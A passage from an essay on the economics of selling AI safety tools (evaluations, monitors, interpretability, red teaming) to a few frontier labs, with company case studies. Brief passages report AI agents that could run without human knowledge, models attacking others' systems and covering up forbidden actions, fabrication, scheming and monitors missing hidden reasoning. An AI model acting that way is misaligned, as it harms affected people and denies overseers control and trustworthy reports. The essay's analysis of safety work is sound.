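One of the two technologies failed to find a market. ASML paused work on 450-millimetre machines in 2013, when chip makers were no longer eager for them. Chip makers began using extreme ultraviolet machines in mass production around 2019, and ASML was the only company that made them. Its yearly sales rose from €4.7 billion in 2012 to €28.3 billion in 2024. ASML made a huge investment despite having few buyers, but those buyers could not make the most advanced chips without the machines, and they knew it before ASML had finished spending.

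The remaining remedy is to find more buyers, like the second publisher in the printing example. Sellers of training environments charge four to five times as much for exclusive deals, which give up the protection of having other buyers. A seller that agrees to one should want much of the money before it starts work.

### Access to the model

Labs control the models, which gives them another source of power over evaluators that a publisher does not have over the owner of a printing press.

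Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that companies give access to their models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, and run out of capacity before they can complete a thorough evaluation.

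An evaluator can lose more revenue when a lab withdraws access to its model than when the lab only stops paying. Suppose an evaluator compares five labs' models and charges each lab $2 million for the results, half of what they are worth to it. If one lab stops buying but still allows testing, revenue falls from $10 million to $8 million. If the lab also withdraws its model, the comparisons become less useful to the other four. If their value to each remaining lab drops from $4 million to $3.5 million and the price stays at half the value, revenue falls to $7 million.

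Even organisations that don't depend on labs for payment need their cooperation. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that depends on labs in this way can still report problems at them. After Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models in 2026, METR reported that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. But nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make, or the price increases they decide not to request.

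Controlling access to unreleased models gives a lab less bargaining power over a supplier when the lab runs the tool itself. A supplier of monitoring software, for instance, can deliver the program without seeing an unreleased model. But the supplier then learns less about where its product fails, which makes the product harder to improve.

### Training data and the loss of large customers

Companies that sell training data have sold mostly to a few large buyers for years, so their records are a good test of whether such buyers force the price below cost. They recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write and grade the examples that models learn from.

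Surge AI is the most favourable case. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 with a couple of million dollars of savings and took no outside investment. It was profitable almost from the beginning and had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, according to *Surge AI*, a report by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Sacra estimates that 12 customers paid it more than $1 billion, an average of over $80 million each. Meta alone spent $150 million in 2024.

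Surge charges from 50% more to ten times as much as its competitors, according to Contrary Research. It pitches directly to data scientists, who can judge the quality of its work. Its Google contract began with an unplanned two-hour call with one researcher and grew to more than $100 million a year.

Surge has also lost customers. Cohere moved the work in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from its rivals Mercor and Invisible. The effect of losing OpenAI is unclear because Surge has not published revenue for any year after 2024.

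Scale AI is a much clearer example of what happens when large customers leave. Its revenue in 2024 was $870 million, with about $150 million (17%) coming from Google. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company at a valuation of $29 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Reuters reported that within days Google was talking to Scale's competitors, and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported OpenAI's departure the following week.

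These customers left Scale because they feared that Meta would learn about their plans, not because they had found a better price. Labs often show their data suppliers prototype products and confidential data. ASML had sold smaller stakes to three competing customers at once, whereas Scale sold almost half of itself to Meta, and its founder joined Meta as well. The two deals did not differ in formal control, since Meta's shares carried no votes.

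Soon after Meta's investment, Scale laid off about 200 of its 1,400 employees (CRN, *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment*, 2025). Yet its revenue for 2025 rose to just under $1 billion (Forbes, *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Scale says its data business did best in the second half of the year and became profitable (Scale AI, *Scale's Next Era*, 2026). Revenue from building AI applications for companies and governments more than doubled in the same half, and the US military awarded Scale two contracts worth nearly $200 million in total.

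This recovery is uncertain because Scale's account does not separate Meta's purchases from other sales. Investors also appear unconvinced. Stock Analysis' *Scale AI Stock* (2026) puts Scale's implied value at about $11 billion at the end of November 2026. That estimate is based on rarely traded private shares, but it is far below the $29 billion valuation at which Meta invested.

Scale's competitors took over much of the work it lost. The chief executive of Handshake, which supplies experts to labs, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight. Depending on a few buyers can therefore be dangerous for a supplier even while its industry grows.

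Mercor also gained from Scale's troubles, but in March 2026 hackers broke into its systems through compromised open-source software and took about four terabytes of data, possibly including details of how labs train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

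Mercor's revenue still grew. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, according to financial documents seen by The Information. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that by November, Mercor's chief executive put its gross revenue at $3 billion a year and its customers at more than 100.

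Gross revenue makes a business like this look larger than it is, because most of the money goes straight to the experts. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the documents (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

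That cost structure is also why Mercor could cope without Meta. At a 33% margin, losing $100 million of sales also removes $67 million of costs, leaving Mercor $33 million worse off. A software company with no marginal cost would lose the full $100 million. The data companies' success is therefore good evidence that a few labs don't always force prices below cost, but much weaker evidence that a tool with a high development cost can survive losing a buyer.

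### Training environments and chip-design software

Training environments are closer to safety tools, since a company has to build one before delivering it. Barber and Denain found that contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The $2.53 million that each lab must pay in the base example is about a quarter of 1% of that, so labs can easily afford safety tools, but they may not want them enough to buy them. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

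Sellers have grown quickly on this demand. Prime Intellect, which also runs a hub of free environments, reported more than $100 million in annualised revenue when it raised money in July 2026, according to Contrary Research. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year.)

Opinions differ on how long such businesses can last. andersonbcdefg's *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* argues that an environment loses nearly all its value once models have learned the skill it teaches. The seller can build another, but the easy ideas run out, AI coding tools bring in more competitors, and labs can use free environments instead. Palazzolo likewise sees no lasting advantage that would protect these start-ups from competition.

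*Who Will Win the RL Environment Market*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, takes the opposite view and calls buyer concentration "a feature, not a bug". Wing VC argues that a start-up needs to win the trust of only a few labs and can then work almost as part of their research teams. As a precedent, it notes that around 2019 Scale AI drew over 80% of its revenue from about five companies developing self-driving cars. Scale grew far beyond those customers by selling to a different industry, but doing so helps a supplier only if its skills transfer.

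Companies that sell chip-design software have survived for decades with several very large customers. Synopsys, which shares most of this market with Cadence and Siemens, had revenue of about $6.1 billion in its 2024 financial year. Intel has at times accounted for more than a tenth of Synopsys' revenue. Synopsys and Cadence each spend about a third of their revenue on research and development, so unlike Mercor they have the high fixed costs of a product business. They typically sell licences that last two or three years, and they also have many smaller customers.

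A good part of this software is meant to find mistakes before a chip goes into production, much as a safety evaluation is meant to find problems before a model is released. Chip designers pay for it willingly because a mistake found too late can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months. The suppliers also face a version of the access problem, since they need technical details from the factories that will make the chips. The factories have good reason to share those details, because they get business only if their customers can design chips for them to make.

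Large customers can still hurt these companies. In September 2025, Synopsys' shares fell by more than a third in one day after the company reported weak sales of ready-made circuit designs. It blamed export restrictions and problems at a major chip-manufacturing customer. Synopsys stayed in business with the help of its many other customers, which a company selling only to frontier labs would not have.

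### LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is an evaluation business that sells to the labs. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users type a request, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. In September 2025 the company started charging developers and other businesses for detailed evaluations.

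LMArena announced that its annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December. It reached $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Sacra infers from the speed of the growth that a few large customers supplied most of the early revenue.

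Arena's annualised revenue in June was almost eight times what the tool in the base example needs. But customers pay for the testing they use, so Arena may not earn that much over a full year, and the figure does not show whether it makes a profit. Its costs probably grow more slowly than its sales, because volunteers do the judging. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* contrasts these volunteers with Mercor's experts, for whom labs pay $60 to $200 an hour.

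Demand for Arena returns with each new model because developers use it to collect reactions before a release. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Labs gladly give Arena unreleased models because they learn which version users prefer and may get a high public ranking to advertise. Arena's chief executive told reporters that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale. This suggests that labs pay for Arena from their budget for improving models, which is far larger than anything they are known to spend on outside safety testing.

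A new company can win the same customers quickly. Design Arena, which collects votes on visual design, launched in July 2025 and reached an estimated $60 million in annualised revenue a year later, mostly from a few frontier labs, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. But entering early with plenty of money does not guarantee success. Yupp, which also let the public compare models, raised $33 million and shut down in March 2026.

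Arena also puts trust in its product at risk by selling to the companies it ranks. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* recounts that in April 2025 a group of competitors alleged that Arena's partnerships with large developers had helped those developers game the ranking, which Arena strongly denied. Even Midha (2025), an early investor, listed staying neutral under commercial pressure among the company's challenges in *Investing in LMArena*. A safety evaluator would face the same suspicion with more reason, because a lab would care more about suppressing evidence of danger than about losing a place in a ranking.

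### Which safety tools resemble the successful suppliers

The suppliers that prosper with few buyers mostly sell something that helps their customers earn more. Better training data makes a model more useful, and ASML's machines let a chip maker sell faster chips. Customers also buy again for each new model or generation of chips. A supplier that expects another order could lose it by overcharging or delivering poor work, and a lab that wants to keep a good supplier also has a reason to deal fairly.

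Fewer of these companies are hard to copy. Contrary Research notes that micro1, a small supplier of experts, grew from $100 million to $500 million in annualised gross revenue in eight months, having raised only about $42 million since it was founded. A company that spends mainly on contractors can survive competition from companies like micro1 because it has little investment to recover. A company with high development costs is more vulnerable, because a rival with a similar product can push the price down towards the cost of serving one more customer. ASML and the chip-design companies are expensive to run, and they probably could not have sustained that expense if they had been easy to copy.

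Red teaming for jailbreaks and prompt injection is much like the data business. Labs need it for every release, and a model that resists attacks is easier to sell to a bank. Much of the cost is labour, which a supplier can cut when orders fall, while an archive like Alice's takes years to build. But Surge and its competitors, which earn most of their money elsewhere, already offer red teaming to the same labs and may push the price down.

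Interpretability could also increase a lab's revenue if it helped engineers diagnose and fix model failures, which is roughly how Goodfire markets Silico. Interpretability tools are hard to copy because few people can do the research. They are also the kind of tool most exposed to hold-up, because no other customer can use a version adapted to one lab's models.

Monitoring earns money for a lab if customers trust monitored agents with more valuable work. Demand for monitoring then grows with use of the agents rather than with the number of new models, and a supplier that charges by usage would share in the growth. But a monitor that is mostly instructions to another company's language model may not be hard to copy.

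Evaluations of dangerous abilities fit the pattern least well. Labs repeat them for every model, and secret questions or rare expertise can make them hard to copy, but a good result rarely wins the lab a customer and a bad one may delay a release. The lab benefits mainly by avoiding a disaster, a scandal or a conflict with a regulator, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

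A safety company can raise a lab's willingness to pay by selling data to fix the weaknesses its tests find. Surge publishes eight benchmarks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have cited some of them when releasing models. Contrary Research argues that a company whose test reveals a weakness is the natural supplier of the data to correct it. A safety company could do the same with prompt injection, publishing the test and charging for training data that makes models more resistant. This would be riskier for a test of deception, because a model trained on similar examples might learn to pass the test without becoming more honest, which would make the test less reliable as a warning.

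## Why AI developers build their own tools or buy the supplier

A lab that dislikes a supplier's price can often do the work itself. Labs already run about two thirds of the evaluations they disclose, and they employ many of the researchers who know how to build safety tools. Economists call this choice "make or buy". Ronald Coase raised it in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), where he asked why companies exist when people can buy what they need from one another. He answered that buying has costs beyond the price, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, and write and enforce a contract. A company therefore takes on tasks until doing one more itself would cost as much as buying it.

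Oliver Williamson expected a company to make something rather than buy it when the work needs investments that are useful to only one customer, when neither the company nor a supplier can foresee what the work will require, and when the need recurs often enough to justify a permanent team. Building a probe for a lab's unreleased models fits that description well. But Williamson also saw a reason to buy, because an outside supplier can spread its costs over several customers.

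### The cost of building alone

In the base example, building the tool alone costs a lab $12.67 million a year. Buying it from a supplier shared with four other labs costs $2.53 million, a saving of $10.13 million. Building makes sense only if the lab can cut the cost by 80%, or if its own version is worth $10.13 million a year more than the supplier's. If the tool is worth only $4 million a year to the lab, as in the bargaining example, building it at full cost would be a mistake even if there were no supplier.

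Labs can achieve some of that 80%. An in-house tool has to work with only one family of models and one set of internal systems, and it needs no sales staff. More importantly, the lab may already employ the right people for other reasons. If four researchers each cost $1 million a year and spend half their time on a monitor, the lab pays $2 million a year for it. This is less than the lab's share of the outside supplier's costs because the lab has charged the years of research behind the monitor to another budget.

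### Secrecy, fit and Arrow's paradox

Besides cost, developers consider the security risk of using an outside supplier. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who copies them has the model. An interpretability tool reads the activity those weights produce, so its supplier needs either the weights or a way to run its software next to them. Training data is sensitive too, since it would help a rival learn how the lab got its results. Hackers may have taken such details in the theft at Mercor, a supplier, and events like that make a lab prefer its own staff.

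A supplier can reduce this problem by letting customers run the tool on their own infrastructure. The enterprise version of Goodfire's Silico allows this, according to the research firm Verdantix. This protects the weights, but a customer who needs help from Goodfire's researchers may still have to show them what the model is doing.

Some tools also work better when they are part of training. OpenAI has built GPT-Red, a language model that attacks other language models. ASCII.jp's *LLMは何を考えているのか？* (2026), a Japanese digest of MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI trained the attacker and defender against each other over many rounds, and that this made GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model. An outside red team brought in shortly before release can find weaknesses, but it can take part in months of training only if the lab gives it access from the start.

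Another obstacle, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that buyers cannot judge what a piece of knowledge is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. If a start-up finds a way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning, a lab's researchers will want to know how the method works before they sign a contract, and a good explanation may be all they need to build it themselves. A patent offers little protection, since outsiders would not know that the lab was using the method.

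An evaluator can partly avoid Arrow's paradox by selling results. It runs its secret test on the lab's model and shows the lab a few of the failures, but not the questions. An interpretability company has a harder time, because the lab faces a version of the same problem. The lab cannot find out how well the tool works on its newest model without giving the supplier access to that model, which it wants to keep secret. An in-house team avoids both problems.

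### What the labs have built

Anthropic's *Research* lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability and red teaming. The alignment team tests whether the company's models stay honest and harmless in many situations and works on the safety structures around them, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. These teams cover most of what an outside safety company could offer.

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved its work closer to the products start-ups hope to sell. For years its main aim was to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into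 text has gone better. Tools that do this now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic's J-lens tool shows roughly what such a translation looks like. It displays words the model might be about to produce. ASCII.jp reports that it repeatedly displayed "panic" and "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6 decided to make something up.

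Lindsey gives two reasons for the change that also affect outside suppliers. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Text-only monitors, which outside companies can easily supply, will therefore miss more. Monitors that read internal activity become more valuable, but they need the access labs are most reluctant to give.

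The other reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This work is urgent and embarrassing, so it favours people who already have access and have signed the company's confidentiality agreements.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. So at least two of the largest potential customers for interpretability now have their own staff working on its practical uses. An outside supplier has to offer something better than those teams can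 make, or something they have stopped working on.

### When AI writes the code

The cost of writing software used to be one of the main things a lab saved by buying a tool, but that cost fell sharply in 2026. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

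If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three and a half months of one person's time adds about $146,000, bringing the total to roughly $270,000 before counting the colleagues who helped. Six such engineers working for 18 months would have cost $4.5 million. A rewrite is easier than a new program because the old version shows exactly what the new one has to do. But a lab copying a supplier's product is in much the same position as GitHub, because the supplier has already worked out what a useful monitor does and the lab can look at the finished one.

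Suppose AI lets a lab build and maintain an equivalent of the tool in the base example for $2 million a year. The lab will not pay a supplier more than that, even if the tool is worth $4 million to it. At that price, a supplier with the old costs and five customers falls $2.67 million short each year. But the supplier can use AI too, and if its total costs also fall to $2 million a year, it needs only $400,000 from each lab to cover them.

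| | Old costs for both | AI cuts only the lab's cost | AI cuts both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to a lab of building alone | $12.67 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Yearly price that covers the supplier's costs with five labs | $2.53 million | $2.53 million | $0.4 million |
| What a lab saves each year by buying | $10.13 million | Nothing: buying costs $0.53 million more | $1.6 million |

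When AI helps labs and suppliers equally, sharing a supplier still cuts the cost by 80%, but the saving falls from $10.13 million a year to $1.6 million. A lab that would need a very good reason to give up the larger saving may well spend the extra $1.6 million to do the work itself, because that keeps its weights away from outsiders and avoids negotiating a contract.

The supplier that invested just before costs fell is in the worst position. It has already spent $20 million and must now compete with the labs' own engineers and with new companies that can break even at $400,000 per lab. Labs may also benefit from cheap code sooner than suppliers, because they can use their strongest models before releasing them and do not pay retail prices.

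However, much of a safety tool's cost is not code. AI cannot replace the hours that METR buys from programmers to find out how long its tasks take people, or Alice's archive of harmful material. Researchers also have to design and run experiments to show that a monitor works, for example that a probe detects deception and not just a pattern that often accompanies it in the test examples. Suppose that software accounts for $8 million of the $12.67 million and AI cuts that part by 90%. Building the tool alone then costs $5.47 million a year and a one-fifth share costs $1.09 million, so a lab still saves almost $4.4 million a year by buying.

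AI is beginning to do some of the research as well. Silico grew out of an internal Goodfire tool, and The Cognitive Revolution describes Silico's purpose as giving customers Goodfire's expertise, including its research taste and its methods for checking results. If Goodfire can put that expertise into an agent, a lab with stronger models may be able to do so too, though it would still need an outsider for an independent opinion.

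### Liao's case against evaluation start-ups

Thomas Liao's *Why eval startups fail*, from May 2025, largely argues that good evaluation work ends up inside the companies that build models. He argues that people who can design good tests leave for model development, that customers who can use a test well can also test for themselves, and that developers learn to game any test that matters. He makes an exception for safety evaluations.

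The evidence from 2026 on whether AI developers draw talent away from suppliers is mixed. Goodfire, a supplier, has attracted people from developers. According to the company, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Nick Cammarata came from OpenAI. But Goodfire does interpretability, which gives researchers a scientific problem of their own, and it has raised far more money than a typical evaluation start-up. Even a large and successful supplier can lose the person who built it, as Scale AI did when its chief executive left for a customer.

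Liao's claim about customers was well supported when he made it. The Information's *Revenue Lags at AI Evaluation Startups* reported that Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, was earning $50 million a year by December 2024. Only 2% of that, about $1 million, came from Weave, its product for testing AI applications. Other sellers of evaluation software also had modest revenue. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, the founder of one such start-up, hacktrace, concluded from talking to engineers that most AI products need logging, ordinary quality checks and good taste instead of evals. He had little reason to make up an argument against buying his own product, but he was describing companies that build applications, not frontier labs.

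Arena is the main evidence against Liao's claim. OpenAI and Google can test a model as well as anyone, but both pay Arena for access to its large pool of public volunteer judges. So the claim seems right only for tests that require skill alone, without something a lab lacks, such as an audience, rare data or independence.

Gaming is still a problem, but each test that developers learn to beat also creates demand for a replacement. LLM Stats sells "contamination-proof" benchmarks, meaning tests that models have not seen in training. According to Y Combinator's *LLM Stats*, most models' training data already contains the classical tests. The seller gains from this demand only if the price covers a new test every few months, and the break-even table for short-lived tools shows how steeply this raises the required price.

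Liao's exception has held up reasonably well. Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation by September 2026, and labs continue to cite outside safety tests in their system cards. The most likely explanation is that a lab cannot vouch for its own safety, so the argument that capable customers will do the work themselves is weaker for safety testing. But there is much less public evidence about what safety evaluators earn from labs than about Arena's revenue.

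### Goodfire

Goodfire is the best-documented case of a safety company that could have sold either its tools or itself to a lab. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, founded it in 2024 with McGrath and Dan Balsam. Ho had previously founded RippleMatch, where Balsam was the founding engineer, and his list of for-profit alignment ideas appeared at the end of 2023. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round.

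The company's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024. Contrary Research describes it as a hosted service that let programmers change a model's behaviour by directly controlling "features", units of computation inside the model. A service that runs on the supplier's computers suits models whose weights anyone can download, but a lab would hesitate to upload a secret model to it.

In 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic invested $1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article that draws on The Information's reporting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability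 Research*. But Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of the round, and the company kept its own, much larger interpretability team.

Goodfire raised $150 million in a third round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, and says the company works with customers "deeply and selectively". One of its first customers was Prima Mente, a start-up whose model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, a signal that the scientific literature had not described, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire had therefore built a business outside the frontier labs before it released Silico, its second main product,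 which customers can run next to their own models.

By then Goodfire had raised about $207 million in the three rounds. At $12,000 per seat per year, it would need to sell 17,250 one-year Silico subscriptions to take in that much, before paying any running costs.

OpenAI approached Goodfire in the summer of 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and that its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. An OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers decided that the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. In November, Goodfire agreed to place researchers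 inside OpenAI instead.

OpenAI appears to have wanted particular people as well as software. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata published an essay on 15 October arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons, the basic units of computation, in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with the help of modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

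Experts disagreed about how much this was worth, even though they could read the essay. One OpenAI employee thought that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a harmless-looking neuron may do something different in combination with others. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considered it important work but warned that the old and new percentages do not measure the same thing. He also quoted an observer who noticed that the most excited people at OpenAI were not interpretability researchers, while the specialists were calmer. Arrow's paradox assumes that buyers will know what knowledge is worth once they see it, but in interpretability they may not know even after seeing all of it.

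### What a neutral supplier loses

Goodfire's reason for staying independent makes sense given that Scale AI lost much of its work from other labs after Meta bought 49% of it. An interpretability company would probably lose its other customers at least as quickly, because its staff learn how a lab's models work and where they fail. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire did not have this effect. OpenAI still considered buying Goodfire, and later let Goodfire's researchers work with its internal models.

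In the base example, five labs share a supplier's costs of $12.67 million a year, paying $2.53 million each. If one lab buys the supplier and the other four leave, the new owner has to pay the whole $12.67 million. The other four need another supplier with the same costs, and pay $3.17 million each. Together, the five labs now spend $25.33 million a year on tools that do no more than the original supplier's did.

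A supplier also becomes less useful in some ways when a lab buys it. If it stops working with other labs, it can no longer notice that the same fault appears in several labs' models. If it also tests models, its reports on its owner's models are no longer independent. These losses are smaller for a tool that customers run themselves without revealing anything to its maker. In 2026, for example, OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes free red-teaming software, but a rival lab could in principle keep using such software without sharing any secrets.

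However, an owner who turns down $5 billion to stay independent and wants a return of 10% a year needs the company to earn about $500 million a year in profit. If five labs supplied all of this profit, each would have to pay $100 million a year, even if Goodfire had no costs. That is about the size of Google's contract with Surge for training data, and 40 times the price of the tool in the base example. Goodfire's managers must therefore expect labs to spend on interpretability as they now spend on data, or expect many other customers or a higher offer later.

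### A sale as a way to recover costs

The possibility of such an offer can persuade investors to fund a tool that sales alone would not support. In the bargaining example, a supplier that settled separately with each lab at $2 million a year fell $2.67 million short every year, or $8 million over the tool's three-year life. Investors who looked only at sales would refuse to fund it. But a 10% chance of selling the company for $100 million would be worth $10 million to them on average, which is more than the $8 million shortfall. In practice, they would want to do somewhat better than break even, because they have to wait for the money and may lose all of it.

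The figures are much larger for Goodfire. A sale at $5 billion would be worth about 24 times the $207 million it has raised. If investors owned half the company, a 9% chance of such a sale would be enough to return their money on average. So they could reasonably fund years of research without forecasting how many labs would buy Silico.

A lab may pay more for a supplier than the tool's future sales would justify because it also gains a team that would take years to assemble and keeps that team away from rivals. A lab in a safety crisis may also place a high value on speed. A supplier can therefore be worth buying even if it has never made a profit or finished a product.

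But the few companies that could buy an interpretability start-up for billions are largely the same ones that could buy its tools. A start-up with only one interested lab has little bargaining power when selling itself, just as when selling software, and needs a second bidder to get a good price. A lab that already owns one interpretability company also has less reason to buy another, so investors in the second and third companies are less likely to get the same reward.

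A lab can also hire a start-up's most valuable researchers one by one. Paying ten people $20 million each would cost $200 million, a small fraction of $5 billion, and the start-up's investors would get nothing. Staff are less likely to leave if they hold shares they can't sell for several years, or if they would rather do their research outside a lab. Goodfire has both a high valuation and scientists who have already left large labs once. A start-up that makes an ordinary monitoring tool may have neither, in which case a lab that wants its knowledge has little reason to buy the company instead of hiring its researchers.

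## What open-sourcing a safety tool does to the market

A lab may be able to download a safety tool instead of building or buying one. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share the code, usually for free. Governments, non-profits, start-ups and labs have all released safety tools this way. A free tool can leave a seller with almost nothing to charge for, but it can also give every lab a tool that none would have paid for alone.

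### The price a free tool leaves

Customers who can get a free version will pay only for what it lacks. In the bargaining example, a free tool that provided $3 million of the $4 million value would leave the seller at most $1 million to charge each lab, well short of the $2.53 million it needs. The seller would still fall short if the free tool provided anything more than $1.47 million of the value, or about 37%.

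The labs don't necessarily lose when this happens. A complete second tool would cost $12.67 million a year and add only $5 million of value across the five labs. A seller would do better to start from the free code and build only the missing part. If that costs $4 million a year, the five labs can cover it by paying $800,000 each. Free software can end the market for a complete tool and create one for additions to it, unless somebody also releases the additions for free.

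Free tools do more harm when investors expect them but nobody releases them. Suppose investors think there is a 30% chance at the end of each year that someone will release a free version and end sales. Over three years, the seller can expect 2.19 years of sales (1 + 0.7 + 0.49), and the price it needs from each lab rises from $2.53 million to $3.03 million. The labs would still gain at that price, but if investors doubt that the labs will agree to it, they won't fund the tool, and the labs may end up with neither a paid version nor a free one.

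Sacra describes a mild form of this pressure in red-teaming software. Nvidia's free scanner, Garak, has made it harder to charge for basic attack tests, so in Sacra's view a competitor such as Promptfoo has to win customers with reports, collaboration features and regular updates.

### Sharing the cost of a free tool

Together, the five labs in the example value the tool at $20 million a year, which is $7.33 million more than it costs. They could split the cost of paying one organisation to develop it as open-source software. Nobody would have to negotiate each lab's price after development, and no lab could buy the supplier to keep the tool from its rivals. But labs could free-ride, because a lab that pays nothing can still use the tool.

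| Labs that pay | Yearly cost to each | Yearly gain for each lab that pays | Yearly gain for each lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.53 million | $1.47 million | None left out |
| 4 | $3.17 million | $0.83 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $4.22 million | Loss of $0.22 million | $4 million |

The plan can survive one free-rider but not two, and every lab would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. A pledge that takes effect only if all five labs sign would help, because a lab that refused would avoid paying but also lose the tool. Outside money would also help. If a government or donor paid $5 million a year, even two labs could cover the remaining $7.67 million at $3.83 million each.

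Labs have pooled small amounts of money for safety work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up with several philanthropies in late 2023. One round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. The monitors work without access to the model's internals. The whole fund roughly equals one year's bill for the tool in the base example, and the philanthropies supplied part of it. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects, so it won't pay for years of software maintenance.

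Technology companies have been more generous towards tools for protecting children. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that an initiative from Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord had raised more than $27 million for ROOST, which provides free software for finding and reporting child sexual abuse material. In November 2026 ROOST started studying how accurate such detection tools are. The funders run very different businesses and have little to gain from detecting abuse better than the others. Frontier labs, by contrast, compete directly, and a tool adapted to their models may reveal things they want to hide from one another.

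### Why organisations give tools away

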